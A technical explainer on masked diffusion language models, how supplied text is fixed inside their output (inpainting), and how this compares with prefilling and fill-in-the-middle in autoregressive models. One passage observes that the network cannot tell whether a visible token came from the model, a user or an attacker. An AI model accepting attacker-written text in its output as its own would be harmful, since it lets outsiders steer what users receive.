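# Steering masked diffusion language models with text placed in their output

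## How masked diffusion language models are trained and write text

A masked diffusion language model writes by filling in blanks. It starts from a row of hidden positions, predicts a token for each one, keeps a few of the predictions, and repeats until nothing is hidden. A token is a unit of text, usually a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Most language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right, and each token depends only on what comes before it.

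A masked diffusion model can use text on either side of a blank, so a person or another program can write part of the output beforehand, such as the last line of a proof or the headings of a form, and leave the model to fill in the rest. Researchers call this inpainting or infilling. It needs no special training because these models already learn to restore missing text during ordinary training.

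### Hiding tokens and restoring them

For each passage of ordinary text, the training program draws a random number t between 0 and 1. It then replaces each token, independently and with probability t, with a mask token, a placeholder that marks a position still to be filled. At t = 0.25 about a quarter of the passage is masked, and at t = 1 all of it is. The word "diffusion" comes from image generators, which learn to remove noise that the training program has added little by little, and masks serve as the noise in masked diffusion language models.

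The network receives the damaged passage and outputs, for every masked position, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. To train LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, minimised this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in H}-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the true token at position i, $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged copy of the passage, H is the set of masked positions, and θ is the network's weights. The sum runs only over H, so predictions at unmasked positions don't affect the loss. At each masked position, the loss increases as the probability the network assigns to the true token decreases. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages, values of t and random maskings.

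In a passage of eight tokens with t = 0.25, the draw might hide two tokens. If the network gives the two true tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, which add up to 2.08. Multiplying this sum by 1/t, which is 4, gives a loss of about 8.3.

The factor 1/t makes up for the small number of masked tokens when t is low. In a passage of eight tokens, two are masked on average at t = 0.25 and each counts four times, while at t = 1 all eight are masked and each counts once, so the expected total weight is eight in both cases. This weighting also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which autoregressive training minimises directly. Older masked models such as BERT masked a fixed share of the tokens, and Nie and colleagues see the varying share as what makes a model that fills in blanks a proper generator of text.

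### One network for every pattern of holes

Eight tokens can be visible or hidden in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Because t varies over the whole range from 0 to 1, training can produce any of them. The chance of drawing one particular pattern with k masks among L tokens, averaged over t, is

$$\int_0^1 t^k(1-t)^{L-k}\,dt = \frac{1}{(L+1)\binom{L}{k}}$$

Every number of masks from 0 to L is equally likely, and so is every arrangement of a given number of masks. For eight tokens, each pattern with three masks comes up on average once in 504 draws. Some patterns show only the start of the passage, which is the situation an autoregressive model always faces. Others show only the end, or both ends with a gap between them. The same weights must handle all of these patterns. With thousands of tokens, training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, so the network's performance on any particular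 one depends on generalisation.

The training loss is equivalent to the loss of a model that predicts tokens one at a time, averaged over every possible order of the positions. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this equivalence that one trained network defines many different probability distributions over text, one for each rule about which position to fill next. The rule matters because real networks predict imperfectly. If the predictions were perfect and the network filled one position at a time, the token probabilities would multiply to the same product in any order.

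The network doesn't receive t as an input either, because the best guess for a hidden token depends only on the visible tokens and their positions.

After this first stage, the developers fine-tune the model on pairs of prompts and responses. LLaDA's fine-tuning used 4.5 million pairs and the same loss, but masked only the response. From then on, the prompt is always visible, and the model writes in the positions after it, called the response positions.

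### Writing an eight-token response

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the response has eight positions. The sampler, the program that runs the network, places eight mask tokens after the prompt and carries out four denoising steps. In each step it runs the network once over the prompt and the whole response, takes the most probable token at every masked position, and uses that token's probability as its confidence. It keeps the two predictions with the highest confidence and turns the others back into masks, so the next step starts with two more tokens visible.

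An invented run might go like this, with □ for a masked position and *end* for the end-of-sequence token, which marks where the text stops:

| Denoising step | Tokens kept | Response afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | "The", *end* | The □ □ □ □ □ □ *end* |
| 2 | "capital", "." | The capital □ □ □ □ . *end* |
| 3 | "of", "Paris" | The capital of □ □ Paris . *end* |
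| 4 | "France", "is" | The capital of France is Paris . *end* |

"Paris" is filled in before "France", so when the network makes its final prediction for the fourth position, it can use the word "Paris" to the right.

The sampler decides how many tokens to keep by reversing the masking process. To move from masking level t to a lower level s, it turns a fraction s/t of its new predictions back into masks. With eight positions, going from 1 to 0.75 re-masks six, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 re-masks four of those six. Re-masking the least confident predictions works better in practice than choosing at random, although in theory the choice should be random because the training masks were. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems, LLaDA's base model (before fine-tuning) solved 64.7% of problems when the sampler re-masked the least confident predictions and 52.3% when it chose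 at random.

A sampler can instead choose positions where the most likely token leads the runner-up by the widest margin, or keep every prediction whose probability passes a threshold, so that easy stretches fill quickly and hard ones slowly. Keeping two or more predictions from the same step is called parallel decoding. It saves passes through the network but can cause errors, because the tokens are predicted independently of one another.

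Visible tokens, including those the sampler has kept, stay unchanged through all later steps. *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the basic properties of the process. Some newer models, however, can revise what they have written.

### Attention in both directions

LLaDA's network is a Transformer, the same design that autoregressive models use. An operation called attention lets each position draw on information from other positions. Autoregressive models restrict attention with a "causal mask" (unrelated to the mask token), which blocks each position from using anything to its right. LLaDA has no causal mask, so every position draws on the whole sequence.

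Nie and colleagues tested models on 496 pairs of adjacent lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, a model had to produce the next one or the previous one. GPT-4o, an autoregressive model from OpenAI, got 82.7% of the next lines and 34.3% of the previous ones. LLaDA got 48.8% and 42.4%. LLaDA's lower score on next lines suggests it had learned the poems less well, but its accuracy fell by only 6.4 percentage points when it had to produce the previous line.

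An autoregressive model can store the internal values it computes for earlier tokens and reuse them for each new token, because those values never change. LLaDA's attention is two-way, so a new token anywhere changes the values at every position, and the original version of the model recomputes the full sequence at every denoising step.

### Blocks, and the length of the response

In block decoding, the sampler divides the response into consecutive blocks and finishes each block before starting the next, still filling positions within a block in any order. This was almost necessary for LLaDA's fine-tuned version. With a response of 512 positions, Nie and colleagues measured 12.9% on GSM8K when the sampler picked the most confident predictions across the whole response, and 73.8% when it used blocks of 32 tokens with everything else the same.

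The fine-tuning data causes this. To give all the responses in a batch the same length, the developers padded the short ones with end-of-sequence tokens and trained the model to predict the padding too. As a result, the model assigns very high confidence to end-of-sequence tokens, and a sampler that always keeps the most confident predictions produces far too many of them. Blocks force the sampler to fill in the beginning of the response first. The base model was not trained on such padding, and blocks made almost no difference to its results (64.4% against 64.7%).

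The same padding lets the model give answers shorter than the fixed response length. The loop must start with a definite number of mask tokens, so whoever runs the model normally sets the length in advance. If the answer is shorter, the model fills the remaining positions with end-of-sequence tokens, which the sampler removes. The chosen length made little difference on GSM8K, where fine-tuned LLaDA scored 75.3%, 73.8% and 75.3% with 256, 512 and 1,024 positions. The standard loop cannot add positions if an answer needs more.

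LLaDA uses blocks only during sampling, and its network still attends to the entire response, including later blocks. A *block diffusion* model is also trained with blocks. It learns to fill the current block given the finished blocks before it, and later blocks are not part of its input. The computer can therefore store and reuse its work on finished blocks, and the response can grow one block at a time until an end-of-sequence token appears. However, text placed in a later block can't influence an earlier one, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to set the end of a response in advance and have the model write towards it.

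### LLaDA, Dream and the tests they take

Most experiments with inpainting use one of two models. One is LLaDA-8B, from Renmin University of China and Ant Group. Its developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. The version in their first paper had not gone through reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on tasks and learns from a score.

Dream-7B comes from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started with the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and trained it further on 580 billion tokens of masked text. An autoregressive network uses its internal state at one position to predict the token at the next, and Dream keeps that offset to preserve what Qwen2.5 had learned. Dream also replaces the uniform factor 1/t with a separate weight for each masked token, which is larger when visible tokens are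 close by. The base model scored 81.0% on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 21.0% for Qwen2.5, but scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5 on several general tests.

Four benchmarks recur in this work:

- GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH500 has 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- AMC has problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, contests for school students.
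- HumanEval asks for short Python functions, which the grader runs against tests.

In June 2026 a team from Renmin University and ByteDance brought out iLLaDA, an improved LLaDA. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, kept the loss and the two-way attention and raised the training text to 12 trillion tokens. They changed the fine-tuning as well. Masks now fall on prompts and responses alike, and each response ends with a single end-of-sequence token instead of a row of padding. At generation time the sampler appends a block of masks, fills it, and appends another if the text hasn't ended. Their comparison of fine-tuned models, in percent:

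| Model | Training tokens before fine-tuning | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 2.3 trillion | 77.5 | 42.2 | 49.4 |
| Dream-7B | 18 trillion (as Qwen2.5) + 0.6 trillion | 81.0 | 39.2 | 55.5 |
| iLLaDA-8B | 12 trillion | 89.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | 18 trillion | 91.6 | 75.5 | 84.8 |

Small differences between papers' figures mean little, because the LLaDA paper of 2025 reported 26.6% on MATH for the same fine-tuned model, well below the 42.2% here. The gap to Qwen2.5 is too big to dismiss that way. Nie and colleagues think most of it comes from the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not. That's plausible, because the two base models score about the same (averages of 63.9 and 63.3 over eight tests), but Nie and colleagues left testing it for later. Qwen2.5 is also a model from 2024.

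By the usual estimate, masked models also need about 16 times as much training computation as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Turok and colleagues argue that more than a third of this gap is an artefact, because the usual estimate is a bound that assumes tokens are filled in random order. When they computed the exact likelihood under the confidence rule that samplers use, the factor fell to about nine.

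### Larger and faster models in 2026

Converting an existing autoregressive model, as Dream's developers did, has become the standard way to build large diffusion models. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted two of Ant Group's models, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. They treated an autoregressive model as a block diffusion model with one-token blocks, then raised the block size in stages to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, which made the whole sequence a single block. They did most of the training at that size, then reduced the block size to around 32 to make generation fast. In *LLaDA2.1*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) added token editing. According to *Targeted Remasking* (2026), the model can replace a token in the current block when it gives a different token high enough probability, and the block freezes once no masks or edits remain.

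Google's DiffusionGemma, announced on 10 June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*), is the fastest of the openly available models. It writes in blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 1,500 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 processor, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). Gemma 4, the autoregressive model that Google converted to make it, produces 204 tokens a second, or 303 with a technique that drafts several tokens ahead. Moving the network's weights out of memory takes up most of each pass, so a pass over 256 positions takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass for one token, and DiffusionGemma needs only about 12 passes to write a block. Its advantage shrinks as one processor handles more requests at once, and from around 32 simultaneous requests Gemma 4 has the higher total output.

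Faster generation lowers quality somewhat. DiffusionGemma scored about the same as Gemma 4 on GSM8K (96.3% against 96.7%) but well below it on AIME 2026, a much harder mathematics contest (69.1% against 88.3%).

DiffusionGemma is often listed with masked diffusion models but isn't strictly one. Its training replaces tokens with random tokens from the vocabulary, whereas LLaDA's replaces them with masks. Generation starts from 256 random tokens. At each step, the sampler accepts the least uncertain predictions and fills the other positions with new random tokens. Nothing in the input marks a position as empty, so any token in the current block can still change. Google DeepMind give an example in which the prompt asks for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1 and had to correct itself at the end. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but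 changed it to −15 on the next step as the reasoning developed later in the block, and finally to −25, which is correct. This is a single example chosen by the developers, but it shows later text changing earlier text within a block.

A third kind of text diffusion represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds random noise to those numbers instead of corrupting the tokens themselves. Image generators do much the same with pixels. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, says this approach flourished in 2022 and nearly disappeared after 2023. He suspects one reason was a 2023 estimate that it needed 64 times as much training computation as an autoregressive model. By 2026 it was coming back. Mardani (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, presented Sigma, a continuous model with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions whose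 scores on GSM8K and HumanEval are competitive with those of masked models.

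## How supplied text is fixed in the output and the rest filled in

Inpainting changes only the sequence of tokens that the sampler starts with. Ordinary generation starts with a mask in every response position. For inpainting, a person or program first replaces some of those masks with the supplied text, and the sampler then fills in the remaining masks as usual.

The whole procedure has five steps:

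1. Choose the number of response positions, L, and the set of positions, F, that will hold the supplied text.
2. Write the supplied tokens at the positions in F and a mask token at every other position.
3. Run the network over the prompt and the whole row to get a prediction for every masked position.
4. Keep the most confident predictions and turn the others back into masks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no masks remain, without ever changing a position in F.

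The starting state, for positions i = 1 to L, is

$$z_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } i \in F \\ \text{mask} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is the supplied token for position i. If F is empty, this is ordinary generation. F can be a single run of tokens or many scattered ones, anywhere in the response. Zhao and colleagues use an equivalent formula to place pieces of a reference solution in the response during training, with each piece at the position it had in the original solution. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Infilling Anchors for Format-Constrained Generation in Diffusion Large Language Models*, use it to place tags that mark where the reasoning and the answer begin and end.

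A standard sampler meets the last condition in step 5 without extra work, because it fills only masked positions and supplied tokens aren't masked. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Instruction Following in Diffusion Language Models*, formally define the sampler as picking positions from a set of masked positions that never includes the supplied text. They also count only masked positions when they calculate how many tokens to keep at each step, so a row with 12 masks and four denoising steps gains three tokens per step, however much supplied text it holds.

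### A word problem with a hint in the middle

Suppose the prompt is: "Mia has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9 pencils. How many are left?" The response has 16 positions, and someone has written the hint "36 − 9 =" at positions 7 to 10. That leaves a gap of six positions on each side. An invented run might go like this, with the hint in bold:

| Denoising step | Tokens kept | Response afterwards |
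|---|---|---|
| Start | none | □ □ □ □ □ □ **36 − 9 =** □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | ".", "27", *end* | □ □ □ □ □ . **36 − 9 =** 27 □ □ □ □ *end* |
| 2 | "=", "36", "." | □ □ □ = 36 . **36 − 9 =** 27 . □ □ □ *end* |
| 3 | "3", "Answer", ":" | 3 □ □ = 36 . **36 − 9 =** 27 . Answer : □ *end* |
| 4 | "×", "12", "27" | 3 × 12 = 36 . **36 − 9 =** 27 . Answer : 27 *end* |

The hint affects both gaps. To its right, "27" is easy to predict because the subtraction is already there. To its left, the network fills in "36" at position 5 before it writes the multiplication, because the hint reveals the product. By step 4, it only has to complete a calculation whose result is visible.

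The position of the hint also fixes how many tokens the model can write in the gap. The first calculation here happens to need exactly six tokens, so the model could not have written it in this form in a gap of four. A later section covers how much room to leave.

If the hint had been wrong, say "35 − 9 =", the loop would have run the same way. The sampler would have kept "35", and the obvious token for position 11 would have been "26". The network would have had to fill the left-hand gap from conflicting inputs, since the problem gives 36 but the hint requires 35.

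### Why the model needs no retraining

After step 2 of the example, the row holds four supplied tokens and six that the model wrote. The network receives all ten as a token and its position. LLaDA's network doesn't receive the masking level, so it has no record of how many steps have passed. A row that starts out partly full is therefore the same input as a row that the sampler has partly filled. Random masking during training produced many rows like this, with visible text before, after and between the masked positions. Zhao and colleagues say this is why masked models can use hints.

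The input therefore has no built-in marker of whether a token came from the model, a user, a developer's template or an attacker. Special tokens do mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, but supplied text sits after that boundary, where the fine-tuning data always had the response.

The network might still pick up indirect signs, such as a change of style or a sum that doesn't work out. Developers can also write a marker into the text, as Nie, Li and colleagues do by wrapping their supplied text in tags that name the kind of constraint it sets. But because these tags are part of the text, anyone who can write into the response can add, copy or omit them.

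Training also encourages the network to rely on visible tokens. Every visible token in LLaDA's training rows was the true token from the passage, so LLaDA had no chance to learn that visible text might be wrong. According to *Targeted Remasking*, a correct token pushes a neighbouring prediction towards the right answer, a wrong token pushes it away, and a mask doesn't push it in any particular direction. The paper discusses the model's own mistakes, but the network receives a mistaken hint in the same way, as visible tokens.

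### Why images need more work

Developers usually train an image diffusion model on pictures that each have the same level of noise throughout. A clean patch inside a noisy picture is unlike anything in the training data, so a program can't just insert the known part of a picture and leave it unchanged.

*RePaint* (2022), a method for filling holes in pictures, rebuilds the known region at every step. It takes a fresh copy of the original, adds enough noise to match the current stage, and pastes the known pixels over the model's output, which then remains only in the hole. Because the two parts are calculated separately, they may not match where they meet, so RePaint adds noise to the combined picture and repeats the step several times before moving on. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which applies the method to dead regions in a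 particle detector, gives the same reason for the repeats. At the last step the copy has no added noise, so the known region matches the original exactly.

A masked text model avoids this because each token is either intact or hidden, never partly noisy. Supplied tokens are in their final form from the start, and the network was trained on sequences that mix intact tokens with masks. Some image models now work similarly. *AsyncPatch Diffusion* (2026) lets each region have its own noise level, so the known region can stay clean while the model removes noise from the rest.

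### When visible tokens can change

A standard masked sampler never changes a visible token, so it preserves supplied text. But this also prevents it from correcting its own early mistakes, so several newer methods let the sampler change visible tokens. With these methods, supplied text reliably stays intact only if the sampler protects it.

*Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReMDM, a remasking sampler that can hide a token again after revealing it. At each denoising step, ReMDM turns each visible token back into a mask with probability σ. It works with existing masked models without new training.

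Even a small σ can erase supplied text. If a token has a 2% chance of being remasked at each of 50 steps, it has a 36% chance of staying in place throughout (0.98⁵⁰). The chance that all the tokens in a four-token hint stay is under 2%. The model may well predict the same words again, but they would then be its own output and no longer a constraint on it.

The sampler can avoid remasking supplied text by setting σ to zero at those positions, since σ can differ from token to token. One version of ReMDM remasks a token more readily if the network gave it a low probability when the sampler revealed it. Supplied tokens have no such probability, so they need to be given a score. Wang and colleagues give masked positions an infinite score in this calculation, which makes their σ zero, and the same score would protect supplied text.

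Other remasking rules check whether each visible token still looks likely. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) adds such a rule to LLaDA and Dream. After each filling step, the sampler can remask visible tokens to which the network now gives a probability below 0.7, up to three times per position. An unprotected hint would be especially likely to be remasked if it contained something the model would not have generated itself, which is often the reason for giving a hint. The algorithm skips the prompt and one further set of positions, and a program could exempt supplied text in the same way. The corresponding algorithm in *Targeted Remasking* exempts only the prompt.

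**Token editing.** LLaDA2.1 can replace a visible token directly, without masking it first. If $v_i$ is the network's most probable token at position i, the sampler replaces the current token $x_i$ with it when

$$v_i \neq x_i \quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(v_i \mid x) > \tau_{\text{edit}}$$

The threshold $\tau_{\text{edit}}$ is 0.5 in the model's standard high-quality setting. The rule, as Bie and colleagues write it, has no exception for supplied tokens. The generation program does leave prompt positions unchanged, according to *Targeted Remasking*, so it can already protect a position, but whoever supplies text in the response has to extend that protection to the supplied text.

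In the pencil problem, editing could correct the wrong hint. If "3 × 12 =" were already visible and the network gave "36" a probability of 0.8 where the hint has "35", the sampler would replace "35" with "36". Editing can also replace correct text. *Targeted Remasking* reports a question whose answer was 857. LLaDA2.1 had the right first digit but replaced it with a 6, at a probability of 0.64, while the surrounding text was still incomplete.

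The sampler replaces an unprotected token only if a single alternative passes the threshold, so a very unlikely token can stay when several plausible replacements split the probability between them. In the sentence "He felt very purple", the network gave "purple" a probability of about 0.00002, but the sampler kept it because the best alternatives, "sad" and "happy", had only 0.12 and 0.11.

LLaDA2.1 also differs from LLaDA in what it learned about visible text. *Don't Commit Alone* (2026) explains that LLaDA2.1's training rows contain wrong visible tokens as well as masks and correct tokens, and that the network learns to correct the wrong ones and reproduce the correct ones. However, the training program picked the wrong tokens at random from the vocabulary. *Targeted Remasking* points out that the model's own errors make sense in context and tend to agree with the words around them. A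 person's mistaken hint would usually be of that kind too, and it's unclear how much the training helps with such hints.

DiffusionGemma is one of the models that start from random tokens. Its sampler redraws every position in the current block at every step, so if a program wrote a hint only into the starting row, most of it would probably be gone after one step.

Van Puyvelde, Gulluk and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models for Interactive Radiology Report Drafting*, kept the supplied text fixed by writing its tokens back twice per step. They did this before the network ran, so that its predictions took the supplied text into account, and again after the sampler's update, so that the new random draw didn't overwrite it. This resembles RePaint's pasting, except that no noise is added to the supplied text. The supplied tokens must also be written into the final output,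 because Google DeepMind's published algorithm returns the network's top predictions rather than the row of tokens it has been updating.

The method needs no retraining, and the model uses fixed text that comes after a gap as well as before it. Van Puyvelde and colleagues removed one sentence from the middle of each of 249 chest X-ray reports and had DiffusionGemma fill the gap. Another language model judged 15.7% of the new sentences equivalent in meaning to the originals when only the text before the gap was fixed, and 28.5% when the text on both sides was fixed.

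The lack of a mask token also makes supplied text harder for the network to recognise. *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that with random-token noise, a corrupted position can draw its original token by chance. At the first step, a short hint in DiffusionGemma is surrounded by some 250 random words that look just as real. The network must infer from the words alone which ones belong together, so a short or unusual hint may have little influence until more of the text has settled.

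### Text fixed in a later block

In block decoding, supplied text may lie in a block that the sampler hasn't reached yet. Whether the sampler can use that text while filling the current block depends on how the developers trained the model.

LLaDA's network attends to the whole sequence even when the sampler fills it in block by block. So if a 128-token response ends with the supplied words "The answer is 27", the model can use them from the first token it generates in the first block.

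Later positions may influence the current block unevenly. *Accelerating Diffusion Language Models via Structured Suffix Modeling* (2026) measured attention from the current block to the positions after it. Attention was high for the nearest positions, dropped quickly, levelled off, and rose again in the last block. In ordinary generation those later positions hold only masks, and real words there could well receive more attention. The paper uses this pattern to save computation by leaving out many later positions, mostly in the middle. A program that combined this shortcut with inpainting would have to keep all the supplied text.

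In a block diffusion model such as LLaDA2.1, text supplied in a later block cannot influence the current block. The sampler sets up each block only after finishing the previous one, as *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) describes. With blocks of 32 tokens, text fixed at position 70 falls in the third block, which covers positions 65 to 96. The model writes the first 64 tokens without it, so only the five tokens at positions 65 to 69 can lead up to it. If the first two blocks already support a different answer, the model has to try to connect them to the fixed text in the third.

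LLaDA2.1 has an optional mode, Multiple Block Editing, that softens this by letting the model return to finished blocks and revise them in light of newer ones. Supplied text might then affect earlier passages that were already finished, but Bie and colleagues tested the mode only as a way to improve benchmark scores, which it did, though it ran somewhat slower. The mode also means that supplied text in a finished block may need protection for longer.

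The dependable solution is to keep the supplied text and the gaps that depend on it in one block. Nie, Li and colleagues define their block to cover the gaps on both sides of the supplied text. Van Puyvelde and colleagues could do the same with DiffusionGemma because a full X-ray report fits in its 256-token block. In a longer document, DiffusionGemma would generate the opening blocks without conditioning on any text fixed near the end.

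## How left-to-right models handle text that comes later

If someone fixes the first sentence of an autoregressive model's response, the model continues from there. A sentence fixed later in the response is much harder to take into account, because the causal mask hides it until the model reaches it. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason infilling with autoregressive models has needed special training or sampling methods. Some of these methods work well, and for a single gap in code they do about as well as inpainting.

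### Why inserting the later text isn't enough

Take a response with fixed text on the left, a gap, and fixed text on the right. By Bayes' rule, the right distribution for the gap is

$$p(\text{gap}\mid\text{left},\text{right}) = \frac{p(\text{gap}\mid\text{left})\;p(\text{right}\mid\text{left},\text{gap})}{\sum_{g} p(g\mid\text{left})\;p(\text{right}\mid\text{left},g)}$$

The first factor in the numerator is the probability that the model writes this gap text after the left-hand text, and ordinary sampling already draws from that distribution. The second is the probability that the right-hand text comes next. An autoregressive model can compute the second factor for any one gap text in a single pass, since all the tokens are known. The denominator is hard to compute because it sums over every possible gap text, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to fill a gap of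 ten tokens.

A model that writes only two tokens shows what goes wrong if a program ignores the second factor. The first token is *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1. The second token is *1* with probability 0.1 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*. Now someone fixes the second token as *1*:

| First token | Probability of writing it | Probability that *1* follows | Product | Correct share |
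|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 50% |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 50% |

The first token should be *a* 50% of the time, but a left-to-right sampler picks it 90% of the time because it chooses the first token before the second one has any effect. Similarly, in ordinary sentences, a model may well write "lovely" after "The restaurant was", which makes no sense if the fixed text continues with "so we never went back".

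Constrained decoding has this problem too. It blocks any token that would break a rule, such as the grammar of a data format. In this example, the rule is that the second token must be *1*. Neither *a* nor *b* breaks that rule as the first token, so neither is blocked and *a* still comes up 90% of the time. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) draws the same distinction between enforcing a constraint token by token and sampling from the correct distribution over whole texts.

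A masked diffusion model learns the formula's result from examples, so it doesn't calculate the formula either. Among training passages with *1* in second place, half begin with *a*, so a well-trained network given a mask followed by *1* assigns a probability of about 0.5 to *a*.

### Prefilling the start of the response

In prefilling, a developer writes the first words of a response and the model continues from them. No supplied text comes later, so the model's ordinary predictions already have the correct distribution. Prefilling also takes almost no extra compute, because the model processes the supplied words once and caches the results.

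Anthropic's documentation page *Using the Messages API* gives an example in which a developer asks the company's Claude model a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant". The developer prefills Claude's reply with "The answer is (" and limits the output to one token, and Claude returns "C". Prefilling also switches off the separate reasoning Claude can do before answering, on models that accept it.

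Anthropic now offers prefilling only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and returns an error if a developer tries it on a later one. The change began with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can still prefill it. Researchers also use prefilling in training, as in a method called Prefix-RFT, which starts the model off with the first part of a worked solution.

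A program can extend the idea to later text by letting the model write for a while, stopping it, appending the next fixed piece, and letting it continue. Every piece then appears word for word, and the model conditions on each one when it generates the text after it. But it generates each gap without access to the piece that follows, so the output has the same bias as in the two-token example.

### Describing the later text in the prompt

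The simplest way to show an autoregressive model some later text is to put it in the prompt, with an instruction such as "end your second paragraph with this sentence". The sentence then comes before everything the model writes, so the causal mask no longer hides it. The prompt can list any number of passages, and the method works with any model that follows instructions, including those available only as an online service. Nie, Li and colleagues used it to include GPT-4o and two other autoregressive models in their tests of how well models write around supplied text.

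The method offers no guarantee, because the model has to reproduce each piece itself and may reword it, move it or leave it out. Anthropic warns developers who replace a prefill with an instruction that the instruction doesn't guarantee how the response starts, and recommends checking the text in code and resending the request if the check fails. An instruction can also use more tokens than a prefill. For the question about ants, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 32 tokens, including some reasoning, to return one letter, while the prefilled example used one token.

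It is also unclear which distribution the text in the gaps then follows. If the prompt says that the second token must be *1*, a capable model will probably write *b* more often than before, but nothing in its training pushes the share of *b* towards exactly half. Instructions are good enough when any sensible text will do, but less suitable when a researcher wants a fair sample of what the model would have written before a given ending. One such case is sampling the reasoning that leads to a known answer. Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *No Compute Left Behind*, call exact sampling of this kind intractable for autoregressive models and say the usual approximations need either careful prompting with hints or a second trained model.

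### Training a model to fill in the middle

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, found a cheap way to teach an autoregressive model to use text on both sides of a gap. Their training program cuts a document at two random points, which gives a beginning, a middle and an end. It then moves the middle to the back:

$$(\text{beginning},\ \text{middle},\ \text{end}) \rightarrow (\text{beginning},\ \text{end},\ \text{middle})$$

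Special tokens mark where each part starts, and an end-of-text token follows the middle. The network and the loss stay the same. To fill a gap, a program gives the model the text before the gap, the text after it, and the marker that opens the middle. The model writes until it produces the end-of-text token, and the program inserts the result into the gap.

In the two-token example, fill-in-the-middle training reorders "*a 1*" so that *1* comes before *a*. In the reordered text, *a* follows *1* as often as *b* does, so the model learns the correct 50% directly, as a masked diffusion model does. With a single gap, fill-in-the-middle models therefore condition on the text on both sides.

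Bavarian and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without rearranged documents. Rearranging half of the documents did no measurable harm to ordinary left-to-right writing. In further runs, rearranging 90% did no measurable harm either, but rearranging all of them did. They also tried teaching a model to fill in missing text after it had trained on 100 billion tokens without rearranged documents, fine-tuning it in 16 different ways. Only one run caught up with a model that had learned the skill from the start, and it took another 50 billion tokens.

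The position of the cuts in training strongly affects how well a model fills gaps. In a test where gaps could start and end anywhere, even inside a token, a model filled 1.5% of gaps correctly when the training program cut only between lines, 10.2% when it cut between tokens, and 32.1% when it cut between any two characters. Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA hide whole tokens in training, so a gap that starts in the middle of a word is probably hard for them too.

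The most common failure is generated text that never connects to the fixed ending. The model has to write towards that ending and stop at the right point, and if it reaches the token limit first, the text breaks off. In one example from Bavarian and colleagues, a story about a childhood spent on video games jumps from "skip classes and go to" to a fixed ending about an interest in AI research. With ordinary output, a program can often trim the last unfinished line, but here the trimmed text would still have to connect to the ending. A missing end-of-text token is a useful warning sign, so a program can draw several samples and prefer those that finished.

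Older designs could also use the text on both sides of a gap. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) traces generative infilling back to BART and T5, which use one part of the network to read the damaged text and another to write the missing spans. The gaps they were trained on were usually shorter than a sentence. *Meet in the Middle* (2023) added a second model that writes from right to left, so the two models fill a gap from both ends until their texts meet. According to *DreamOn* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), training on rearranged documents is now standard for models that write code, including StarCoder, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. It suits code editors because programmers usually have code both above and below the cursor.

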